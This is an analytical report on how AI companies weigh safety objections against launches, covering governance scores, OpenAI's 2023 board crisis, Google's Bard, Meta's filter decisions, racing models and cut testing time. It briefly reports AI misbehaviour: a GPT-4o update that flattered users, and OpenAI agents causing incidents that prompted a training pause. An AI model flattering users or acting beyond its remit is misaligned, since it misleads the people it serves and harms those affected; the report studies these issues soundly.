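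Other companies have similar gaps. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies on their commitments to search for previously unknown kinds of risk. Nine scored 0% and the other three at most 10%. Meta did better on risks that emerge after deployment, because it plans workshops with experts and allows for new categories of risk. But its process applies only when a model could enable someone to carry out a whole threat scenario, and a tester will rarely suspect that much at first.

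### What 12 companies commit to

Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored each published framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one where it met the highest standard. Phrases such as "we may consider" earned lower scores than firm promises. One researcher initially assessed how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and another assessed governance. Two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

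Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision found at any company for each criterion would have scored 54%. On governance alone, such a company would have scored 75%, while the median was only 20%, so most companies could have copied much better governance rules from others.

Three of the governance criteria directly concern who could resist a launch: a dedicated risk executive, a board committee responsible for risk, and internal audit, in which staff independent of the launch team check how the company manages risk.

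| Company | Risk executive | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 50% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |

Most of the 12 companies had written down a procedure for making a go or no-go decision but had not given anyone the job of challenging that decision. Ten companies' frameworks scored at least 50% for describing how the decision is made. The median score for a risk executive was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit.

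The researchers caution that these scores measure only documents. A large company may have auditors whom its AI framework doesn't mention. A company may break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had committed to share. The method also can't distinguish a well-designed process from a poor one. SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it scored, that of the Emirati company G42.

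A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a safety committee or officer can stop a release. OpenAI earned 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, the best result for any advisory committee, although executives can ignore the group's advice or decide without it. Anthropic earned 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, but the researchers could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge the people who make them; an officer with both roles would have to challenge their own decisions.

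### When OpenAI's board removed its chief executive

The board's power to reverse a decision is the strongest check in OpenAI's framework. The board's most dramatic use of its formal authority came before that framework existed, when it dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Within five days the company agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo remained on the board.

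Nobody seriously disputed that OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Sam Altman. But they lacked real authority, because the employees and Microsoft could leave them in charge of an almost empty company, and nearly all the employees threatened to quit together. Aghion and Tirole leave quitting out of their basic model, in which the superior's choice never makes the subordinate worse off than having no project. They note that subordinates need the option to quit when a decision can seriously harm them.

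The directors also had a problem that a tester would recognise, because their charge against Altman was a judgement about his honesty and they gave employees little evidence at the time that anyone could check. Many employees knew Altman well and hardly knew the directors, and people tend to believe those they already trust when they can't check a claim themselves.

The dispute was not about a particular release, so it is only indirect evidence about the power to stop one. Employees can accept a delayed model much more easily than the loss of their chief executive, and a board that failed to remove the executive might well succeed in delaying a release. But Aghion and Tirole's account of boards may explain why directors seldom intervene. In the arrangements they describe, a subordinate acts freely and the superior can reverse the decision later, but doing so is very damaging. The superior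 therefore steps in only when the likely loss from the decision is larger than the damage from reversing it. In 2023 OpenAI's directors learned that this damage could include losing their own seats. Their successors might reasonably hesitate to override an executive on the basis of a few testers' unease.

### The case against many vetoes

A company could let any of several safety experts block a release, so that their advice can't be ignored. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a danger in such arrangements, which they call the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, and each imperfectly estimates whether it would do good. The action happens if even one of them is too optimistic, so larger groups take it by mistake more often. When each person has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides, and the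 risk is that a good release is blocked by mistake.

The first tester in the earlier invented example warned about 60% of harmful releases and 10% of harmless ones. To illustrate the size of the effect, the table shows what would happen over 1,000 releases, 20 of them harmful, if the company gave vetoes to several testers with the same record and independent errors.

| Who can block a release | Harmful releases blocked, out of 20 | Harmless releases blocked, out of 980 | Chance that a blocked release was harmful |
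|---|---|---|---|
| One tester | 12 | 98 | 10.9% |
| Any one of three testers | 19 | 266 | 6.6% |
| Any one of five testers | 20 | 401 | 4.7% |
| At least two of three testers | 13 | 27 | 32.1% |

With five vetoes, the company would stop almost every harmful release and about two in five harmless ones. In the example, delay was worthwhile only when the probability of serious harm was above 6.25%, so the average block under this rule would not be worthwhile. Requiring two of three testers to agree works much better. It stops slightly more harmful releases than a single tester would, and far fewer harmless ones.

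This argument is strong, but it depends on how much a serious harm would cost. At $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the rule of five vetoes would prevent about $55 billion more harm than the two-of-three rule and cause only about $19 billion more in delays. People who fear a catastrophe can therefore reasonably want a different rule from people who fear an annoying product. A company could use both rules, letting a single veto stop a release over the gravest dangers and requiring agreement between testers for everything else.

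The figures also hold only if the testers judge independently. Colleagues who work together and share the same concerns will often make the same mistakes. Adding vetoes would then block fewer good releases than the table shows, but requiring two testers to agree would also filter out fewer mistakes. People may also behave differently once they hold a veto. Some will use it more carefully than they would give advice, and others will hesitate to use it if everyone can see who stopped the launch.

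Companies also differ from the example in that the people who can stop a release rarely want exactly the same things. Aghion and Tirole point out that a conflict of interest between several superiors can make a veto by one of them more likely. When superiors decide together, a subordinate may be able to play them off against each other. If a launch team needs the consent of a safety officer, a security chief and a lawyer, any one of them can stop the release. If it needs only a majority, it can concentrate on the two who are easiest to persuade.

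Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's original argument applies more directly to the industry than to a single company. If ten developers can each release a dangerous kind of model and nine decide against it, the most optimistic one can still release it. Too many vetoes inside a careful company would delay harmless models without stopping another developer from releasing a dangerous one.

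## Safety teams at Google, Meta and OpenAI

For years Google's leaders refused, partly on safety grounds, to release a chatbot that the company's researchers wanted to launch. In March 2023 they released a chatbot that two of the company's reviewers had wanted to block. Executives made both decisions, so a difference in formal authority can't explain why safety objections prevailed only the first time.

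### Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

Around 2018 a Google engineer, Daniel De Freitas, started building a chatbot as a side project. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that the team named it Meena, published a research paper about it in 2020 and asked to release it, even if only in a limited form. According to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, Google's leadership refused because Meena did not meet the AI principles on safety and fairness that the company had announced in 2018.

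De Freitas and another researcher, Noam Shazeer, kept improving the system, which they renamed LaMDA. They looked for ways to add it to Google's voice assistant and asked for a public demonstration. Executives turned them down several times. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asked both men to stay but did not promise a release. They left in late 2021 to start a chatbot company.

It isn't clear how much of this caution came from safety staff. Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google at the time, recalls in an interview reported by ITPro that many colleagues were sceptical of LaMDA and raised possible safety problems. But executives also had commercial reasons to wait. They feared for Google's reputation and for search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. They had seen Microsoft withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016, after users provoked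 it into supporting Hitler. Safety advice that also protected the search business was easy for executives to follow, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict.

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed that LaMDA was sentient. He says that Google considered releasing a version in May 2022 and decided against it when his claims caused controversy inside the company. Google maintained that his concerns had no merit. If his account is right, they still helped to stop a release because they were embarrassing.

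Meanwhile, researchers who studied the risks of language models were losing influence. Margaret Mitchell had joined Google in 2016 and found wide support among employees for work on AI ethics, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. She and Timnit Gebru came to co-lead the ethical AI team. Gebru left in December 2020 and Mitchell in February 2021, after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models. Google denied that it had fired Gebru and called the research insufficiently rigorous. It still kept LaMDA from the public for two more years, so a company can be cautious about a product even while its safety researchers are losing influence.

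### Bard and the race with ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in December Google's leaders declared a "code red". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) reported that by January, employees at Google and Meta were describing pressure to move faster on AI. Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, met the executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council, which considered sensitive projects, and told them that Pichai was pushing hard for a release. Jen Gennai, who ran the Responsible Innovation group, was at the meeting. In a recording that reporters heard for The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, she recalled his message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line."

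Gennai's group was responsible for upholding the AI principles. Google scored products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for release, and Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) describes a December meeting where she discussed those scores with her staff. Products still had to reach 100% on child safety. She suggested that they might not need 99% on fairness, and that "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough for a launch. Scoring gave little protection here, because the company could keep measuring fairness and accept a lower score.

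Google then asked employees to try Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA. One called it "a pathological liar". Another said it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a message asking the company not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the message.

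In March two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation. They believed that Bard was not ready, despite its safeguards, and recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process told reporters that Gennai removed this recommendation and played down the risks. She disputes that, saying she corrected inaccurate assumptions, added risks the reviewers had missed and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch. She also said the reviewers were not supposed to comment on whether to proceed, because Bard was an "experiment".

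According to her explanation, the reviewers could describe dangers but couldn't recommend stopping Bard once Google had classed it as an experiment. The leaders who approved Bard may therefore not have known that two reviewers wanted to block it, much as the launch director of Challenger had not heard about the engineers' recommendation. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, Google Cloud and sensitive subjects such as children or biometrics. In Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*, another former employee recalled that during the later launch of Gemini, Bard's successor, reviewers could ask product teams to run tests and the teams could refuse. This account comes from one anonymous source, but it agrees with what Bloomberg's sources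 said about Bard.

### Whether the evidence or the market had changed

Google had some new evidence in Bard's favour. It said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy scores over the years. It could also see from ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by spring 2023, how the public would respond to a chatbot that makes mistakes. Google launched Bard to a limited group, with guardrails and disclaimers.

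Microsoft put limits on its new Bing chatbot in February after users reported false and disturbing answers. Google's own testers were reporting that Bard gave dangerous advice, and LaMDA still invented facts.

The timing favours the market explanation, because Gennai suggested a lower fairness standard in December, about three months before her reviewers submitted their evaluation. Google said there was a lot of excitement about chatbots and it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it was not perfect, which is a reason unrelated to safety.

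A change in the market can be a legitimate reason to accept more risk. Once people could get bad advice from ChatGPT, delaying Bard prevented a smaller share of the harm, and Google lost more by waiting. By the earlier formula, a warning then had to be stronger to justify a delay. This reasoning might have justified releasing Bard over the reviewers' objection, but it gave no reason to keep their recommendation from the people making the decision.

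Nobody has shown whether the two reviewers were right. Neither Bloomberg nor The New York Times reported that Bard's advice had injured anyone, but both articles appeared within weeks of the launch. Bloomberg relied on 18 current and former employees and the Times on 15. Both articles describe the same evaluation and may share some sources, so they can't be treated as fully independent.

### Facebook and posts that were "bad for the world"

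Meta (called Facebook until 2021) once had a pre-launch review that staff called "eat your veggies". Facebook's *Investments to Fight Polarization* (2020) described it as a rigorous process for vetting new products. In a dispute over the news feed later that year, employees drew influence from their own measurement rather than from this review.

A team at Facebook surveyed users about whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that posts seen by many people were more likely to be rated bad for the world. The team trained an algorithm to predict which posts users would rate that way, and showed those posts less prominently. In early tests, this made objectionable content less visible but also reduced "sessions", the number of times users opened Facebook, a measure executives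 watched closely.

The team then tried a version that demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. Users saw more objectionable content than in the first experiment, and sessions did not fall. Facebook approved the second version.

An internal summary described the first results as "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and said this had motivated the team to try another approach. So the people who wanted a better news feed weakened the proposal themselves, apparently before any executive had rejected it. An outsider who saw only the formal decisions would have counted this as a success for the safety staff, because the company approved their final proposal.

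A survey result is an imperfect measure of harm, because a user might call an accurate report of a massacre bad for the world. Still, the team had a figure for the harm that worried them, which OpenAI's testers lacked in April 2025. The figure helped them succeed in part, but it didn't show how many lost visits a given reduction in bad posts was worth, and the company had a strong habit of protecting visits.

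Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, responded that Facebook had never changed its news feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the employees who had talked to reporters had no authority over such decisions. His first claim is consistent with the experiment, because a fall in visits can decide a close case without being the only consideration.

Facebook's executives sometimes accepted safety proposals quickly. Days after the November 2020 presidential election, employees showed Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, that false claims about the vote were spreading fast. He agreed to give more weight to the company's quality scores for news publishers. Staff had this measure ready because they had spent months preparing for such emergencies. Some asked to make the change permanent, but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, said the company had always meant it to be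 temporary.

### Instagram's cosmetic-surgery filters

In late 2019 Meta's staff argued about Instagram filters that mimicked plastic surgery, which the company had temporarily banned. Margaret Gould Stewart, then vice president of product design, wanted to make the ban permanent, for reasons closely related to unquantified judgement.

The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group hostile to Meta, quotes Stewart's emails from a court transcript in *Adam Mosseri Haunted by Past Social Media Addiction Comments, Meta Document Deletion* (2026). Reuters and other outlets also covered the exchange. Stewart wrote that nobody could expect much academic research on such a new technology, but that the outside experts Meta consulted were "nearly unanimous on the harm here". The policy, communications and well-being teams wanted to keep the ban while they gathered more data, according to Reuters' *Instagram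 chief defends youth mental health decisions at trial* (2026).

Other executives had doubts. Rolling Stone India's *Instagram Head Adam Mosseri Testifies, Says ‘Problematic Use’ Is Not ‘Clinical Addiction’* (2026) reports that Andrew Bosworth, a senior executive who is now chief technology officer, thought Zuckerberg might want to review the proposal because it was uncertain whether the data showed enough harm. Bosworth found the research compelling but worried that a severe ban would only send users to less restrained apps. His argument concerns how much harm a ban would avert, so it could be right even if the experts were right about the filters. John Hegeman, another executive, warned that a blanket ban would make Instagram less competitive in Asia.

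Leaders received a memo with two options. The table gives the advantages and disadvantages it listed.

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the temporary ban | Reduces well-being concerns; no publicity or regulatory risk | Limits growth |
| Lift the ban but stop recommending the filters | Smaller effect on growth | Notable well-being risk remains |

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Zuckerberg preferred the second option. Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs, warned that people would "rightly" accuse the company of "putting growth over responsibility". Fortune (2023) reported on an unredacted legal complaint against Meta, which alleged that Zuckerberg cancelled a meeting about the filters in early April 2020 and then vetoed the ban. Meta eventually allowed most of the filters again without recommending them, but kept its ban on those that overtly promoted plastic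 surgery.

Stewart objected in an email to Zuckerberg, which *Mark Zuckerberg testifies for the first time ever on social media* (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, 2026) describes without naming her. She wrote that she respected and supported his decision but wanted to record that she did not think it was right. She disclosed that one of her teenage daughters had been hospitalised twice, partly because of body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. She admitted that this might bias her, but thought it also gave her first-hand knowledge that most of the decision-makers lacked. She also told him that "there won't be hard data to prove causal harm for many years, if ever".

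If she was right about the data, requiring proof of harm determined the outcome. The filters had spread too recently for long-term studies, and researchers would have trouble justifying an experiment that exposed teenagers to them to see who became ill. If the company had instead put the burden of proof on those who wanted the filters, as the FDA did with thalidomide, the same lack of data would have kept the ban in place.

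When Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles in February 2026, he said he had not seen enough evidence that the filters were harmful and had a "high bar" for blocking tools that let people express themselves. The opposing lawyer, Mark Lanier, pointed out that all 18 outside experts Meta consulted had raised concerns, according to Associated Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026). If the experts all relied on the same few studies, their warnings were not independent, and raising a concern is not the same as recommending a ban. But such broad agreement among experts Meta itself had chosen deserved more weight than a single tester's unease.

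Zuckerberg also told the jury that withholding the filters would have been "paternalistic". The Daily Journal reports that he called the compromise "quite a reasonable" balance between well-being and free expression. Mosseri testified that he had weighed teenagers' well-being and had never worried about the effect on the share price. He said the company had tried to allow only effects that people could create with makeup, but had trouble defining the line.

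Another exhibit makes Meta's requests for data look weaker. The company had surveyed roughly 269,000 users about bad experiences on Instagram. In an internal message, a Meta researcher wrote that they had received instructions, for policy and legal reasons, to delete the answers about how bad these experiences made people feel. Mosseri said the researcher was mistaken and that Meta still had data from the survey. The message is not specifically about the filters, but it suggests that a company can sometimes influence whether the evidence it asks for will exist.

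In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who became addicted to social media as a child. She won $6 million in damages. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta has appealed and maintains that no one can link teenagers' mental health to a single app. The case centred on features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the experts were right about the filters.

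In August, a former executive who oversaw responsible innovation at Meta told a Tennessee jury that Zuckerberg shut out her views on the filters, but also that Meta's employees generally meant well on user safety (Salvatore, 2026, *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*). Meta had already removed the filters in January 2025, when it shut down all augmented-reality filters from outside developers, according to PBS.

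### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's best-known safety team, Superalignment, had no role in approving launches. The company announced the team in July 2023, led by its co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. Its goal was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date.

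The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever had been among the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members and work into other research groups. In explaining his resignation on X, Leike said that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

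Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do, and that it was committed to doing it. In a longer statement, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they did not know when future models would meet the company's safety bar for release, and that delaying a release for this reason would be acceptable. They did not say how much computing power the team had received. That month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received the promised share of computing power. His sources were unnamed people who knew the team's work.

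These complaints were about research on future systems, and Leike did not claim that the company had overruled his team on a particular release. They still matter for releases, because this kind of research produces the tests that could turn a doubt into a measurement. A team short of computing power produces fewer such tests, which makes it more likely that the next tester with a doubt will have no measurement to support it. Leike was describing a dispute he had lost, but he was unusually well placed to know what his team had asked for and received. He also gave his name at a time when many former employees were bound by agreements not to criticise the company.

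OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. In September 2025 TechCrunch reported that Model Behavior, the team that had found something off about the GPT-4o update, would join the larger group that trains finished models. In February 2026 OpenAI broke up its Mission Alignment team, which promoted the company's stated mission, and gave the team's leader a new role.

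A reorganisation alone isn't evidence that safety staff lost influence. Testers who work with the people training a model can raise doubts earlier, when the model is still easy to change. But moving Model Behavior into the training group would undo the division of tasks that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. A group responsible for training results may have less time and less reason to pursue a vague concern about tone.

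### What safety staff tell researchers

An account of a single dispute can't show whether that dispute was typical. Three academic studies draw on interviews with people who do safety work at several companies, although most of the interviewees worked on ethics and fairness rather than catastrophic risks.

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed "ethics owners", their term for Silicon Valley staff responsible for ethics across a company. Ethics owners have to get results from product teams that report to somebody else. The researchers identified three beliefs that shape the work: that the industry's talented people can be trusted to judge for themselves, that better technology can solve ethical problems, and that whatever the company does must make sense in the market. An ethics owner who accepts these beliefs can get things done, but will find it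 hard to argue that a profitable product should not exist.

Bogdana Rakova and three colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). They found that companies mostly acted on responsible AI in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity or the prospect of regulation. Many interviewees did this work on top of their official jobs, and company performance measures often didn't count it. They wanted reviews to start early in development, with support from leaders and goals that recognised the work. Google's caution before ChatGPT fits the first finding, since it owed much to earlier controversies. That finding also suggests that safety staff will lose influence when the outside pressure is to launch.

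Sanna Ali and three colleagues studied technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) describes three obstacles. Companies organise work around product launches, so a concern that might delay one is unwelcome. They reward teams for meeting numerical goals, and ethics is hard to quantify. They also reorganise often, which breaks up the relationships that these workers depend on to learn about products and persuade colleagues. The researchers found that individuals therefore take a personal risk whenever they raise a problem, especially if they are from marginalised groups.

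Frequent reorganisation is the least obvious obstacle, but it may matter most when a safety judgement is unquantified, because a new manager doesn't know how often a tester's earlier hunches were right. A written record of testers' forecasts would help.

The studies and company cases suggest that three things give safety staff influence. The first is a compulsory launch review, which ensures that somebody hears their objection. Google's mostly voluntary reviews did not ensure this. The second is a metric of their own, which they can use to counter usage figures, as the Facebook team did with its survey, though they may win only a compromise. The third is an executive sponsor who can take a concern to the person who decides, but Stewart lost even though she was a vice president, had Clegg's support and could write to Zuckerberg directly.

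All this evidence probably overstates how often safety staff are overruled. Employees leak documents when they are angry, lawyers show a jury the emails that help their client, and reporters have little reason to write about a product that a reviewer quietly got fixed. People who agree to an interview about the difficulties of ethics work may have had more difficulties than most. Researchers usually promise them anonymity, so readers can't compare their stories with the company's version. There is also an error in the other direction, because staff who expect to be overruled may never raise a concern, which leaves no document to leak. Correcting for both errors would require a complete list of a company's proposed launches, with the reviewers' first recommendation on each and what happened next.

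## How competition, revenue and reputation press on the decision

Once ChatGPT was on the market, Google had more to lose by delaying Bard, and a delay would have prevented less of the harm. Both effects raise the probability of serious harm needed to justify a delay. In the invented example, that threshold was 6.25%. If a rival doubled the loss from a delay and halved the share of harm it averted, the threshold would rise to 25%. The first tester's warning, which implied a probability of 10.9%, would then no longer justify a delay, even though the tester would be no less reliable.

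### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to develop a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

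A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

In a race between two teams with µ and e both equal to 1, suppose neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose total safety, there are no disasters, and each team wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time, and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting safety until a further cut would no longer raise their expected payoff.

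A small cut, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e more than letting the rival succeed. The cut also makes the team's existing wins riskier. Since it wins half the time, this costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when

s × e / µ = 1/2, or s = µ / (2e)

Here that gives a safety level of 0.5. Each team still wins half the time, so neither has gained a lead, but half of all races end in disaster and each team's payoff has fallen to 0.25. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

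Knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.7 and 0.5. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.5, the weaker one could overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.3, and would rather take that risk than let its rival succeed. The stronger team therefore lowers its safety level to 0.2, so that the weaker one would have to give up all precautions just to draw level. In general, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The average lead between two such teams is a third, so two-thirds of races end in disaster.

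The table gives the probability of disaster in four races, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

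In this model, risk falls when teams are less hostile and when skill matters more. Adding rivals usually raises risk, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so loses less by making its wins riskier. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. Risk is never higher when teams don't know their own capability than when they do. But once they know it, as AI developers largely do, telling rivals about it can either raise or lower the risk.

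The model describes a single race with one winner, but AI companies release one system after another and can catch up. It also assumes that each team knows exactly how safe its own AI is. In a real company, when the tester and the product head disagree, it is often about how safe the AI is, and an executive who doubts the tester may think that cutting the testing short adds no risk.

The paper also leaves out customers. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* argued that developers need some kinds of safety for their products to work at all, and proposed adding a government regulator to the model. If customers' preference for safe products offsets half of the score a team loses by being careful, the score becomes c − s/2. In the two-team example without information, the equilibrium level of safety then rises from 0.5 to total safety, which eliminates disasters.

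Customers can reward only the safety they notice. In April 2025, users in OpenAI's trial preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o, even though the flattery was a fault. Customers' preferences protect better against quick, obvious failures than against a hazard that only an experienced tester suspects.

### Less time for testing

Time spent on safety work before release is one of the easiest precautions to cut. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* reported that the company spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer between the end of its training and its release in March 2023. The original GPT-4o came out in May 2024, a year before the update that made it flatter users. The Washington Post reported, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before safety testing of the model began. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed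 at the process."

According to that report, as relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, three people said that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressed to speed up a new testing protocol for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date set by the company's leaders. They finished in a week. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

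The early party invitation put the burden of proof on the testers. Anyone who wanted more time had a week to justify moving a date that the whole company knew. The invitation doesn't prove that the company would have ignored a bad result, since it could have cancelled the party.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that evaluators sometimes had less than a week, and that one current tester called this "reckless" at a time when the company should be more cautious. When the publication Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, but testers still need enough time to test for the dangers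 a framework specifies.

The contrast between six months and a few days overstates the change somewhat. OpenAI's six months for GPT-4 covered all its safety work on the model, including further training, while the few days were the time evaluators had for testing. Companies have also automated many tests since 2023. Outside evaluators still had short deadlines in 2026, when METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1.

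Shorter schedules especially weaken unquantified judgement. A company can run a scored test faster by using more computers, but testers still need time to gain experience with a model. A shorter schedule also gives them less time to turn a suspicion into a measurement, so it may cause the lack of evidence that executives later cite when they overrule the testers.

### When a safety rule depends on rivals

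In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Transformer, the company now promises to keep its original commitments only if it has a substantial lead over its rivals.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, told the publication that the company had hoped its unilateral commitments would lead to legislation or an international treaty, but that neither had followed. He also argued that a company that stopped training leading models while others continued would lose credibility in discussions of risk. Continuing to train leading models lets it study the most advanced systems and press for regulation.

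Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise this type of policy, said the old commitments put pressure on staff to understate what models could do in internal risk assessments, while adding little safety. This is plausible, because if a finding of danger would halt the whole company, everyone involved has a reason to read an ambiguous result as safe. A milder consequence may produce more honest assessments, but it also lets a company admit that a model is dangerous and carry on. The honesty therefore improves safety only if the company takes some other precaution in response.

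Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, accepted the argument that withholding one model does little good if a rival releases something equally dangerous. But he objected that Anthropic's policy describes some unilateral commitments as ones the company "cannot" make, when he thought "will not" would be more accurate. He concluded that voluntary commitments don't work and that governments need to impose rules that companies can't discard so easily. At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, Sam Altman took a firmer line than Anthropic's policy, saying that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

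Anthropic's new condition closely resembles the result for two teams that know each other's capabilities, in which the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. It has the same weakness, because the commitment is relaxed when the race is close. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and either release alone would cause the full harm. Each company can truthfully say that holding back alone would prevent none of the harm, even though they could prevent all of it if both held back.

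Kaplan's argument is also stronger for some hazards than for others. If every leading model can help with a cyberattack, one company's restraint may make little difference to attackers. But a tester's unease is often about odd behaviour in one model. A rival's release doesn't make that behaviour less harmful, and delaying the model may prevent nearly all the harm it would cause.

The policy doesn't fully determine what Anthropic does. In November 2026, the company delayed training a new model although no pledge required it to. OpenAI also temporarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", according to its *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies can therefore stop without waiting for their rivals, although OpenAI stopped after its agents had caused incidents that everyone could see.

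### Revenue and what employees fear

Investors and revenue targets can put pressure on a company to release a model even when no rival is close behind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors its potential market was $30 trillion and reporting two consecutive profitable quarters. The company has since gone public. Investors who buy shares for that growth expect the company to keep selling better models, and an executive who delays a model has to explain the missing revenue to them.

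*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be made safe enough for customers. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers who understood the possible consequences of a release said they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees felt that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

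OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when doing so was costly. It also warned that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, though some insiders see internal deployment as the alternative to release. A company that uses its best model only on its own work loses some sales but can still use the model to develop the next one. Commercial pressure would then fall on internal deployment, which outsiders see less of.

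The sources were anonymous, and Mills doesn't report how many employees share their view. Their fear is also a prediction about executives who had recently held models back. Still, the sources have direct experience of the models, and their distrust affects decisions whether or not it is fair. Aghion and Tirole's theory implies that employees who expect their superiors to have different aims will share less of what they know.

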